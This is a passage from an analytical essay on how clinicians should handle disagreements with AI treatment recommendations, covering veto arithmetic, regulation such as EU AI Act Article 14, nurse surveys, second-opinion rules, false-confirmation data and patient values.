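### A veto as protection against failure

The third argument is that the clinician is a safety check. Even a good system will sometimes recommend something dangerous, and a clinician who reviews each recommendation can stop the dangerous ones before they reach the patient.

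A veto can also block good recommendations, so its value depends on how well the clinician tells the two apart. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that are right. Suppose the clinician rejects a share *v* of the wrong ones, choosing the right treatment instead, and a share *w* of the right ones. The share of patients who get the right treatment is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*v*

This is greater than *a* only if *v*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*). The right-hand side has the same form as in the test for a single fact, but here it applies to the clinician's whole pattern of overrides.

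Suppose a clinician catches half of a system's errors and wrongly rejects 5% of its good recommendations. The results per 1,000 patients depend heavily on the system's accuracy:

| System's accuracy | Errors caught | Good recommendations rejected | Right treatments without a veto | Right treatments with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 30 | 600 | 770 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 900 | 905 |
| 99% | 5 | about 50 | 990 | about 945 |

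The same clinician greatly improves the results of a poor AI system, barely changes those of a good one and worsens those of an excellent one. A supervising physician could therefore lower the performance of a superior AI, as Emanuel and colleagues argue in their JAMA essay.

But the table counts every mistake equally. If the five errors caught in the last row were tenfold overdoses, and the 50 rejected recommendations were only slightly better than what the clinician ordered instead, the veto would be well worth having. A clinician who vetoed only recommendations that looked dangerous would also reject fewer good ones.

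A veto is also valuable when nobody knows which row of the table applies. American hospitals widely adopted a sepsis-prediction model from Epic, an electronic records company. According to Scientific American, researchers who tested the model afterwards found that it fell well short of the accuracy Epic had advertised. (Epic responds that patients had better outcomes in studies of the model in clinical use, and that its second version works better.) Obermeyer points out that no single body approves AI tools the way one approves drugs, so hospitals often have to validate the tools themselves. If a hospital hasn't done so, the clinician at the bedside may be the first person able to notice that a tool is performing badly.

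### Criticism of the clinician in the loop

Regulators and developers often call this arrangement a "clinician in the loop" or "human in the loop". Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, May 2026) that it shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and isn't a reliable failsafe. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to an unnecessary and harmful procedure. To override it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the delay harms the patient and the doctor may face a malpractice claim.

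Following the tool is therefore often easier for the doctor, whether or not it is best for the patient. Toro-Tobon and colleagues also doubt that busy clinicians can reliably correct the errors of complex, opaque systems while looking after patients. In the formula, *v* may be much lower than regulators assume.

Checking also takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. The figure is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser says it rigorously tests its systems.

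In a Lancet Viewpoint, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce human review to cursory approval, according to HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026). Clinicians' skills may also fade. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Jeff Breslin, a nurse who trains others at a Michigan hospital, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Some of the transplant physicians also worried that young colleagues would not develop their own instincts.

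*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, discusses studies in which AI alone outperformed people using the same AI on complex medical reasoning. These results contradict the fundamental theorem of informatics, the principle that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. But the article says that many participants had never used advanced generative AI before and that such tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. It calls for studies with patients in live clinical settings.

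The BMJ article casts doubt on the clinician's ability to catch errors, and the BMJ Digital Health & AI article casts doubt on whether the clinician adds anything. These are good reasons not to rely on the clinician's veto as the main safeguard, particularly for a system that nobody has tested properly, but they don't justify removing the veto. The endocrinologist with good grounds for thinking the nodule is benign should still be able to say so and act on it.

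### What professional bodies and the law say

The main professional and legal texts agree that clinicians should keep control. The American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) makes physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Physicians should also "intervene when technology fails to serve the needs of individual patients", though the framework never uses the word "override".

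The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, said in 2024 that AI should complement clinicians' decision-making, not replace it. The first of six principles in the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health is protecting autonomy, which means that humans should remain in control of medical decisions.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most explicit about overriding an AI system. It requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

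The main objection to these texts is that they specify who may override a recommendation but not when. Dr Parker might read the American Medical Association's framework and ask whether PE-TER has failed to serve her patient's needs, but her judgement and PE-TER's recommendation conflict on that point. Article 14 would ensure that she could reject the full dose of anticoagulant, but it wouldn't help her decide whether to.

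A defender could reply that no general text can list the exceptions in advance. Broken-leg cases matter because the people who wrote the rule didn't think of them. That is fair, but a text could still define what counts as a good reason. Funer and Wiesing come close when they ask for arguments drawn from the individual case. A usable standard might require the clinician to name a fact about the patient, explain why it favours another treatment and have some reason to think the system didn't account for it. Hart's objection would probably meet that standard.

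The requirement to guard against automation bias is also vague. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured override protocols as good practice rather than as an explicit legal requirement.

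### When Article 14 applies

Article 14 doesn't yet bind the maker of any treatment recommender. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices. Software sold to recommend treatment will usually count as a medical device.

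The requirement might never apply to medical devices by default. In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the EU's device laws that would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. The high-risk requirements would then cover them only if the Commission passed a further act, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has proposed amendments that largely keep this plan, but the changes are not yet law.

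General-purpose chatbots are a separate problem. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the generative AI used in primary care often falls outside device regulation. A doctor can ignore a chatbot's answer, so a legal right to override it would add little.

### When staff can't use the power

Clinicians need more than formal authority to override an AI system. In a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that clinicians also need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs and a practical way to intervene.

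National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 members in early 2024. Where employers used software to score a patient's prognosis, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, 40% of nurses said they could not change the score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images and sounds to assess things like pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the software's assessment.

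In an earlier survey by the union, described in Becker's Hospital Review, 24% of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of these roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they were allowed to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

The union campaigns against hospitals' use of AI, and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also mix different kinds of software. A nurse who can't edit a risk score might still be free to treat the patient differently. Some of the disputed choices were about staffing. The figures are better evidence that such restrictions exist than of how common they are.

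Hospitals and staff may also disagree about what the rules are. Beebe once received an alert that a patient with leukaemia had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong and thought the algorithm had not accounted for the leukaemia. As she understood the rules, she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood despite the risk of infection, and the test was negative. The hospital said that its sepsis protocols are recommended but not required, and that it doesn't discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

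If the hospital's account is accurate, Beebe had more freedom than she believed. But staff can't use that freedom to protect patients if they don't know they have it. National Nurses United has pressed for explicit protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice, according to Euronews (2025).

Physicians usually have more authority than nurses, and this mattered in Hart's case. Hart had examined the patient and had a specific reason to withhold the fluids, but his supervisor still told him to give them. The plan changed only after a physician happened to overhear the argument.

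## The case for further inquiry before anyone decides

A hospital could leave less to chance than in Hart's case by requiring another doctor's opinion whenever a clinician and an AI system disagree. Nobody would then have to decide in advance which of the two to trust more. Others think the clinician should first work out what they disagree about, since a second doctor won't help with every kind of disagreement.

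### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, call their version of this requirement the "rule of disagreement". Physicians reach a diagnosis before consulting the system. They can go ahead if the system's diagnosis matches theirs, but have to ask another physician if it contradicts theirs. Kempt and Nagel wrote the rule for diagnosis, but Pozzi and colleagues note that it can be extended to treatment.

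Some hospitals already seek second opinions routinely. In German breast cancer screening, a second expert checks the first physician's diagnosis, because doctors often differ and a mistake can lead to a needless biopsy or a late diagnosis. Kempt and Nagel would let software do such checks and bring in a second expert only when its diagnosis differs from the first physician's.

Advocates of further inquiry don't think the software's recommendation should automatically prevail, however accurate the software is, because a physician can't discuss the disagreement with it. Two doctors who disagree can explain how they weighed the evidence. One may spot the other's mistake, or they may realise that they need another test. A physician can't examine an opaque system's reasoning or change its recommendation through argument. Adjusting its settings until the output looks sensible would only confirm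 what the physician already thought. The physician can't simply ignore the output either, since the point of consulting the system was to check the diagnosis. Choosing either side at this point would leave the disagreement unresolved.

Kempt and Nagel also argue that software can't share responsibility. They imagine a physician who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow the physician to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

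This seems too strong. If the colleague were the country's leading expert on the disease, the physician might be right to adopt the diagnosis and take responsibility for doing so. The example still shows why the physician would want to talk to someone else first. A track record is a reason to trust the colleague in general, but it doesn't reveal whether the colleague overlooked something about this patient.

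Chatbots have complicated the argument about reasons, because a doctor can ask one why it recommends a drug, object to the answer and get a reply. But the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its recommendation, and a model that changes its answer when pressed may just be agreeing with the doctor. Clinicians also differ in how they regard AI advice. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about AI tools for detecting melanoma, some participants compared asking the AI to consulting a colleague with more expertise, and others to consulting a peer or someone less expert.

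Kempt and Nagel admit that the rule has drawbacks. A physician has to make every initial diagnosis, so the software saves less time than it could and does little for places short of doctors. Where there is no doctor at all, they think the need for care outweighs their worries about responsibility.

For treatment, a hospital would also have to define what counts as a contradiction. Giving heparin clearly conflicts with withholding it. But it would be unreasonable to call a colleague every four hours because the AI Clinician recommends a slightly higher vasopressor dose than the doctor chose.

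### When the clinician and the system agree

Under the rule, a physician needs to do nothing more when their diagnosis matches the system's. Jongsma and Sand (2022) object in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs justifying too. Two doctors can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find this out only by comparing their reasons. If a system's opacity prevents a physician from learning why it disagrees, it does the same when the system agrees.

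Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule's logic would require a second physician in every case, so diagnosis would be slower with the software than it was before. They give this as a reason to reject the rule, and suggest that hospitals might do better to make systems easier to interpret and to train doctors to notice when a system's accuracy declines.

How much this matters depends on how often the AI and the clinician agree on a wrong answer (false confirmation). *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025) describes a small study in which 11 physicians each considered 10 possible cases of recurrent ear infection. Rosenbacke set the AI to be wrong in 40% of cases. False confirmation affected 22% of the diagnoses, and the physicians accepted the AI's agreement every time. When the software added an explanation, they questioned the diagnosis in only one of 48 cases.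 One physician said, "I don't change anything where I was right from the beginning."

The 22% partly reflects how often Rosenbacke made the system fail. In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues therefore estimated the rate for other levels of accuracy by multiplying the physician's error rate by the system's. If both are right 80% of the time, they are both wrong in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). The article gives a plausible range of 5% to 30%. The top of this range looks too high, because the lowest accuracies in the reviews it cites were 53% for physicians and 55% for AI, which would give 21%.

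Multiplying the error rates assumes that the physician and the system make their errors independently. A larger dataset suggests that they don't. In a study of melanoma diagnosis, physicians decided whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI system's advice. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, give the results for 109 physicians and 1,508 diagnoses. Before the physicians saw the advice, the diagnoses compared like this:

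| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 853 | 359 |
| **System wrong** | 146 | 150 |

The physicians were wrong 509 times and the system 296 times. They were both wrong 150 times, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. Wies and colleagues call the two sets of answers independent because the physicians gave theirs before seeing the advice, but a lesion that is hard for a dermatologist may also be hard for the software.

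These figures support both sides of the argument. The physician and the system agreed on 1,003 diagnoses, and 150 of those (15%) were wrong. A rule that calls for further inquiry only when the two disagree would have missed these 150 errors, nearly a third of all the physicians' errors. When the physicians later saw that the system agreed with them, they kept 131 of the 150 wrong diagnoses.

The physician was wrong in 71% of the disagreements with the system, and a physician who disagreed with it was nearly five times as likely to be wrong as one who agreed. A hospital that can get only a few second opinions should therefore use most of them on disagreements. Pozzi and colleagues say it is unwarranted to treat agreement and disagreement differently without knowing who is right, but here the disagreement was itself evidence that the physician was wrong.

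As a middle position, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that physicians decide before seeing the AI's advice, and that the software remind them its agreement could be mistaken. Whether the AI agreed or disagreed, the physician would then seek a human second opinion depending on how uncertain the case is, how much is at stake and whether the patient wants one. This is sensible, though the evidence for the reminder is limited. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, such warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI, but the participants were not medical experts and the task was simulated.

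All these figures concern diagnosis. False confirmation may be harder to detect in treatment, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

### Delay and a third opinion

Pozzi and colleagues have two objections to asking a second physician about PE-TER's recommendation. Treatment for a pulmonary embolism works only if the patient gets it promptly, so delaying it for a consultation could cause harm. The second physician might also propose something else, such as thrombolysis, and leave Dr Parker with three plans to choose from.

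The first objection depends on how long the consultation takes. A phone call to a colleague on the same floor might take five minutes, while a specialist at another hospital might not answer until morning. Waiting also means following Dr Parker's plan, because the patient gets close monitoring without drugs until somebody gives one. If the consultation takes all night, she has in effect overridden PE-TER for the night. A hospital that adopts the rule of disagreement should therefore decide what treatment patients get while they wait.

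A third plan isn't always a problem either, because two people arguing over one treatment can easily miss a better one. In Hart's case, the third plan was dopamine, which avoided the danger Hart was worried about.

Pozzi and colleagues also doubt that the second physician will be better placed to settle the matter. How much the second opinion adds depends on how independent it is. Suppose there are two options, exactly one of which is right, and that PE-TER and both physicians are each right 70% of the time. When Dr Parker and PE-TER disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If a second physician agrees with her and all their errors are independent, her chance rises to 70%. If the two physicians always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together, it stays at 50%. The second physician should therefore assess the case before hearing either recommendation.

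A second physician may also be less reliable than the system. In the melanoma study, the system was right in 71% of disagreements, whereas physicians were right on 66% of all lesions. A second physician who did no better than that on the disputed lesions would have been right less often than the system. That doesn't defeat Kempt and Nagel's argument about responsibility, but a hospital adopting the rule to improve accuracy would want to check that it does.

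### What Dr Parker and PE-TER disagree about

Pozzi and colleagues would rather ask why a clinician and an AI system disagree. Their judgements might draw on different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, allow for different levels of risk or reflect different values. Pozzi and colleagues argue that deferring to the system, overriding it and asking a second physician are all ways of deciding which side should prevail.

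The disagreement is easiest to resolve if it comes from different evidence. PE-TER might rely mainly on the CT scan, and so have recommended a full dose of anticoagulant without accounting for the earlier bleed. In that case, Dr Parker should add the missing facts and run it again, if the software allows this. If it doesn't, she can treat the output as advice about a typical patient with this scan and adjust for what she knows about her own patient.

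She should also check that her own evidence is new. She thinks the patient can do without drugs partly because the patient is stable. But PE-TER's comparison patients were stable too, so she can't count stability as a reason to depart from its advice. The patient's bad experiences with anticoagulants are more likely to be new evidence. Gathering more evidence might also help. For example, she could ask a radiologist to read the scan again, because a clot this small might turn out not to be there.

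Suppose instead that PE-TER has the whole record, including the bleed. The disagreement might then be about how much the bleed matters. Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of data a system uses, the harder it is for a clinician to see how much weight each received. To check, Dr Parker could run the case again without the bleed. If PE-TER recommends the full dose more strongly, the bleed had weakened the original recommendation. If nothing changes, the bleed may have had very little weight, or the other reasons for treatment may have outweighed it.

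This test shows how the bleed affected PE-TER's recommendation, but not whether PE-TER weighed it correctly. To judge that, she would need to know how patients with past bleeds have fared when treated as PE-TER recommended, or what a specialist in bleeding disorders thinks. She should also decide before the test which change to make to the record. If she keeps altering the record until PE-TER recommends monitoring, she will make the mistake Kempt and Nagel warn about.

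Dr Parker and PE-TER could agree on every probability and still recommend different treatments. Pozzi and colleagues note that both are risk-averse, but about different risks. PE-TER recommends a full dose to guard against clots, while Dr Parker recommends monitoring to avoid causing a bleed. Repeating the scan won't resolve this difference, and a second physician will help only if they have a better reason for preferring one risk to the other. Dr Parker needs to find out what PE-TER's developers designed it to avoid, and how they weighed a bleed against a clot.

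The remaining differences are about values that PE-TER's goal may not include. Besides surviving, patients may want to understand their condition or feel that someone has listened to them. If this patient would accept a higher risk of death to avoid another bleed, that preference is a reason for monitoring that more clinical data would not reveal. Whether it should settle the matter is a separate question.

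Pozzi and colleagues add that the disagreement gives Dr Parker a duty to be open with the patient. Both she and PE-TER identified a clot, so if she leaves it untreated she must tell the patient about it and watch for changes. In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma recommend a similar attitude, which they call epistemic humility, of acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge and being willing to share them. Dr Parker could say that she favours monitoring, that a well-tested system recommends treatment, and that the research doesn't clearly favour either.

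She may not know which kind of disagreement she has. PE-TER gives her one line of output, and the same line could result from a bleed missing from its data, a bleed given too little weight, or a developer's decision to count only deaths. It makes sense to check the evidence first, since that is usually quickest and a missing fact may explain the whole disagreement.

### Splitting the difference

Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulation, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose and still treats the clot. She would be giving PE-TER's recommendation some weight without following it.

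A short course could be a good plan, but PE-TER could have recommended one and didn't, and it wasn't Dr Parker's first choice either. She needs some evidence for it beyond its being a compromise.

A made-up example shows how much depends on that evidence. Imagine 1,000 patients like this one. Let *w* be how bad a dangerous clot is compared with a serious bleed, so that *w* = 2 means twice as bad. The net benefit of a treatment is then

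*w* × (clots prevented) − (bleeds caused)

| Treatment | Clots prevented | Bleeds caused | Net benefit if *w* = 1 | Net benefit if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full dose | 30 | 40 | −10 | 20 |
| Short course, if it works well | 20 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| Short course, if it works badly | 10 | 25 | −15 | −5 |

Someone who thinks clots and bleeds are equally bad would prefer monitoring to the full dose, while someone who thinks clots are twice as bad as bleeds would prefer the full dose. For both of them, the short course is the best option if it prevents most of the clots and causes few bleeds, and the worst if it prevents few clots and causes most of the bleeds.

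Pozzi and colleagues mention compromises that don't involve a dose in the middle, such as suspending treatment until the diagnosis is clearer or making small changes while watching the results. Dr Parker could monitor the patient tonight and write down what would make her start heparin, such as a fall in blood oxygen. This keeps PE-TER's option available for longer, whereas nobody can undo a serious bleed. The danger is that the first warning sign might be a much larger clot.

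### A busy clinic's need for a protocol

Because disagreements have so many sources, Pozzi and colleagues conclude that it is "not desirable to have a standard protocol" for all of them. They accept that deferring, overriding or asking a second physician can each be right in some situations, and they leave the detailed criteria to future research.

A busy clinic can't wait for that research. Suppose its physicians receive 200 recommendations a day and disagree with a third of them, as in the melanoma study. If each second opinion takes ten minutes, getting one for every disagreement would take about 11 hours of physicians' time a day. Checking the agreements as well would bring the total to 33 hours. Getting second opinions on only the most serious tenth of the disagreements would take just over an hour.

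Without a protocol, tired clinicians will develop their own habits, and probably not the best ones. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who finds it easier to follow the AI than to override it. A doctor like that may start to follow every warning at the end of a long shift, while another may dismiss them all. Patients with the same needs would then get different care depending on which doctor they saw.

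Pozzi and colleagues' conclusion is right about any protocol that decides in advance whether to follow the AI or the clinician, but it is much less convincing about a protocol that sets out what the clinician does next when they disagree. Emergency departments have protocols for chest pain, despite its many causes, because most patients benefit from the same first few checks.

A protocol for disagreements could be short. The clinician writes down a plan before seeing the recommendation, then ignores any difference too small to affect the patient. For larger differences, the clinician checks whether the system had the important facts. If it had them and the wrong choice could cause serious harm, the clinician calls a colleague, who looks at the case before hearing either plan. The hospital specifies what to do when no colleague is available in time. The clinician records the reason for the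 final choice in a sentence, and the hospital later checks which kinds of reason tended to be right.

Dr Parker could complete most of this in a few minutes. It would stop her from overlooking a missing bleed or waiting all night for a specialist, though it wouldn't tell her whether to give heparin. No trial has shown that a protocol like this improves patients' outcomes, so a hospital that adopts one should be ready to change it.

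### Choosing by track record

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) offer a framework that a hospital could apply before a disagreement arises. They were responding to a trial by Qazi and colleagues that bears on whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In their framework, the choice between deferring to the system, scrutinising its output and collaborating with it depends on the relative accuracy of the clinician and the system, and on whether they make different errors.

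The earlier arithmetic supports deferring to a system that is far more accurate than the clinicians who use it. If the clinicians are more accurate, they should examine its advice closely before acting on it. Collaboration helps most when the two are about equally accurate but fail on different patients, because each can catch the other's mistakes. If they fail on the same patients, collaboration won't help much, and the hospital needs a different check.

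This is more practical for a busy clinic than sorting each disagreement by its source, since a hospital can do most of the work in advance. But Dr Parker can't tell from a good track record that tonight's recommendation left out a bleed, or judge PE-TER's general reliability from that one omission. A hospital could use the track record to decide how closely it should normally check a system's advice, and the sources of disagreement to decide what to check.

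How often the AI is right in a disagreement also depends on the clinician. In the melanoma study, the system was right in 71% of disagreements across all physicians, but in 13 of 39 (33%) with the 15 best performers and 104 of 128 (81%) with the 20 worst. Wies and colleagues defined the best performers as those who beat the system's accuracy in the same test, so luck probably exaggerates the contrast. Still, a policy of deferring to the AI could help most doctors in a department while making its best doctors less accurate.

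Wies and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell in a clinic how good a particular doctor is. Experience or weekly caseload might be a rough guide. Many doctors would like to think they belong to the group that should override the system, so a hospital has good reason to measure doctors' skill instead of asking them about it.

PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, and it uses different information from Dr Parker, so the two probably make some different errors. These are both reasons for her to collaborate with it. But PE-TER can't discuss the patient with her, so collaborating mostly means checking what information it had, testing how the bleed affected its recommendation, and asking a colleague about anything still unclear.

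## The case for letting the patient's values decide

A fourth view is that the patient's values should decide between the clinician's plan and the system's, at least when both are medically reasonable. Although a colleague can help Dr Parker judge how likely her patient is to bleed, only the patient can tell her how much another bleed would matter. This view raises the question of whether to tell the patient about the disagreement.

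### What Watson ranked treatments by

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall set out the argument using IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) quotes at length her description of how Watson sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). Watson ranked them by disease-free survival, or how long patients live without the cancer returning.

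Many patients would put survival first, but others might accept a shorter life with less sickness. If nobody explains that the list ranks treatments by survival, a patient may take the top treatment to be the best one, when it is best only for someone who shares that goal. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, warns that "fixed and covert" value judgements could return medicine to paternalism, in which doctors decide what is good for their patients. She wants "value-flexible" systems, which would respond to each patient's goals. She thinks they could improve on current practice by prompting patients to consider what they want.

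Accounts differ on how Watson ranked treatments. The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* reported in 2017 that it ranked them by the strength of the supporting evidence. McDougall's argument would still apply, because even a treatment with excellent evidence that it prolongs life can be wrong for someone who cares more about other things. These conflicting accounts also support her worry about hidden goals, since a patient could hardly be expected to know what the ranking meant.

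### Di Nucci's reply

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning and had overlooked how machine learning could use large datasets to tailor treatment to the individual. He also thought she had blurred the difference between giving advice and making a decision. Watson only gave advice, and it listed each treatment's side effects, so a doctor and patient could choose a lower-ranked option.

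The point about advice is a good one, but a ranking can influence a decision without making it. A doctor with ten minutes for a consultation will probably spend more of it on the first option than on the fifth. Di Nucci came close to accepting this in his later chapter with Jensen and Tupasela. They write that IBM's choice of disease-free survival turned a contested goal into the default, and that being easy to measure isn't a good enough reason to choose a goal.

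The point about tailoring is less convincing. More data might show how likely a drug is to damage the nerves of a 70-year-old woman with diabetes, but not how much she would mind. Software could estimate her preferences from those of similar patients, but it makes more sense to ask her as long as she can answer for herself.

In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) answered that her argument was not "technoapocalyptic" and that systems like Watson bring both risks and opportunities. Her position is close to her critic's, since both want doctors and patients to make the decision, but McDougall also demands that the advice reflect the patient's goals.

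### The same figures for two patients

A made-up example shows why the goal matters. Suppose an oncologist and an AI system agree on these figures for two courses of chemotherapy:

| Per 100 patients | Alive and free of cancer after five years | Lasting nerve damage in the hands |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger course | 70 | 40 |
| Milder course | 64 | 10 |

A system that ranks treatments by disease-free survival will put the stronger course first for everyone. Now let *h* be how bad the nerve damage is compared with dying or having the cancer return within five years, so that *h* = 0.5 means half as bad. Each course can then be scored as

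(patients free of cancer) − *h* × (patients with nerve damage)

The stronger course scores higher when 70 − 40*h* > 64 − 10*h*, which means when *h* is below 0.2.

A retired teacher who mainly wants to see her grandchildren grow up might put *h* at 0.1. The stronger course then scores 66 and the milder one 63. A professional violinist might put it at 0.5, so the stronger course scores 50 and the milder one 59. If the violinist's oncologist favours the milder course and the system recommends the stronger one, neither is wrong about the facts.

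Few patients could put a number on *h*, but a doctor can ask whether they would accept 30 more chances in 100 of lasting nerve damage from the stronger course in return for six more chances in 100 of being free of cancer.

Researchers could also check whether a system leads patients away from what they want. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest using value-congruence, a measure from research on patient decision aids (materials that help patients compare their options). Value-congruence is how well patients' choices match what they say matters to them. It would be a warning sign if violinists who used Watson kept choosing the stronger course.

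### Who sets the threshold

Value judgements can also be hidden in a single number. Software that examines a scan typically calculates the probability of disease and recommends follow-up if it exceeds a threshold. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a commentary in which the ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors object that programmers often set this threshold and that the doctor may see neither the threshold nor the probability.

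The right threshold depends on how the patient compares two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *m* how bad it would be to miss it, and *u* how bad an unnecessary procedure would be. Follow-up is the better choice when

*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *u*

An 80% threshold, which Stanford HAI uses as an illustration, balances the two harms only if an unnecessary procedure is four times as bad as a missed cancer. At 90%, its illustration for a patient who is averse to treatment, the procedure would have to be nine times as bad. Hardly anyone would say that about a minor biopsy, so a threshold that looks ordinary can imply an extreme value judgement.

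Creel and her co-authors propose that patients fill in a short questionnaire about such trade-offs before the examination. The software would then give the doctor the probability as well as a recommendation, and the doctor would apply a threshold that suits the patient. They considered letting the software set a personal threshold by itself, but patients in focus groups at two universities wanted a doctor involved.

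In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2025) asked British clinicians to hold simulated consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean. The clinicians similarly generally preferred a version of the AI tool that showed relevant risks without recommending anything. One complained that a recommendation about a birth had ignored the woman's trauma from her last delivery. The foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing legal claims, funded the project.

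Lawton and colleagues conclude that, for now, such tools should provide information and not recommendations, partly for legal reasons. This would remove the hidden ranking, though someone would still have to choose which risks to display. Clinicians would also lose useful advice from a system that combines many facts better than they do. A system could instead give one recommendation for each goal, such as the stronger course for the longest survival and the milder one for the least nerve damage.

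### What the patient can and can't settle

Dr Parker's patient can decide how to weigh a bleed against a clot, but not how likely a bleed is. Preferences can still make a disagreement about the likelihood unimportant. In the earlier made-up example, a full dose of anticoagulant prevented 30 dangerous clots and caused 40 serious bleeds in 1,000 patients. Suppose Dr Parker expects those 40 bleeds, but PE-TER's data suggest only 20. The better option depends on the patient's view as follows:

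| How the patient sees a dangerous clot | If there are 20 bleeds | If there are 40 bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad as a serious bleed | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Equally bad | Full dose | Monitoring |
| Twice as bad | Full dose | Full dose |

Dr Parker needs to find out who is right about the bleeds only if the patient's view is near the middle row, so it would make sense to ask the patient before spending an hour on the evidence.

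The outcome of the patient's last course of anticoagulants is evidence about the risk of bleeding. A strong fear of bleeding is a reason to give that risk more weight, but not to think it is higher. A clinician who confuses the two might tell a frightened patient that the drug is more dangerous than it is.

If the patient refuses the full dose, the clinician should not give it, but the refusal doesn't show whether PE-TER's recommendation was correct. Some patients can't take part in the decision. Someone with severe sepsis may be too ill to compare risks, so the clinician may have to rely on relatives or on what the patient said earlier.

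### How patients react to a disagreement

This case assumes that patients can hear about a disagreement and still make a good choice. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) tested how people respond by asking 1,606 American adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer and randomly assigning each to one of four sets of results.

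In the first set, a radiologist alone reported a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. In the second, an AI system's report matched the radiologist's. In the third, the radiologist's report was the same, but the AI measured the nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended further imaging immediately. The fourth swapped the two reports from the third, so the radiologist recommended immediate imaging.

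| | Agreement with radiologist (out of 6) | Rating of radiologist (out of 10) | Chose radiologist's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 7.45 | 63.0% |
| AI agreed | 4.55 | 7.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist recommended less than AI | 4.01 | 6.82 | 47.9% |
| Radiologist recommended more than AI | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64.5% |

Participants rated the radiologist lower only when the radiologist recommended less than the AI. The radiologist gave that group the same advice as the first two groups, so the drop of about 15 percentage points in the last column came from learning that the AI had found a higher risk.

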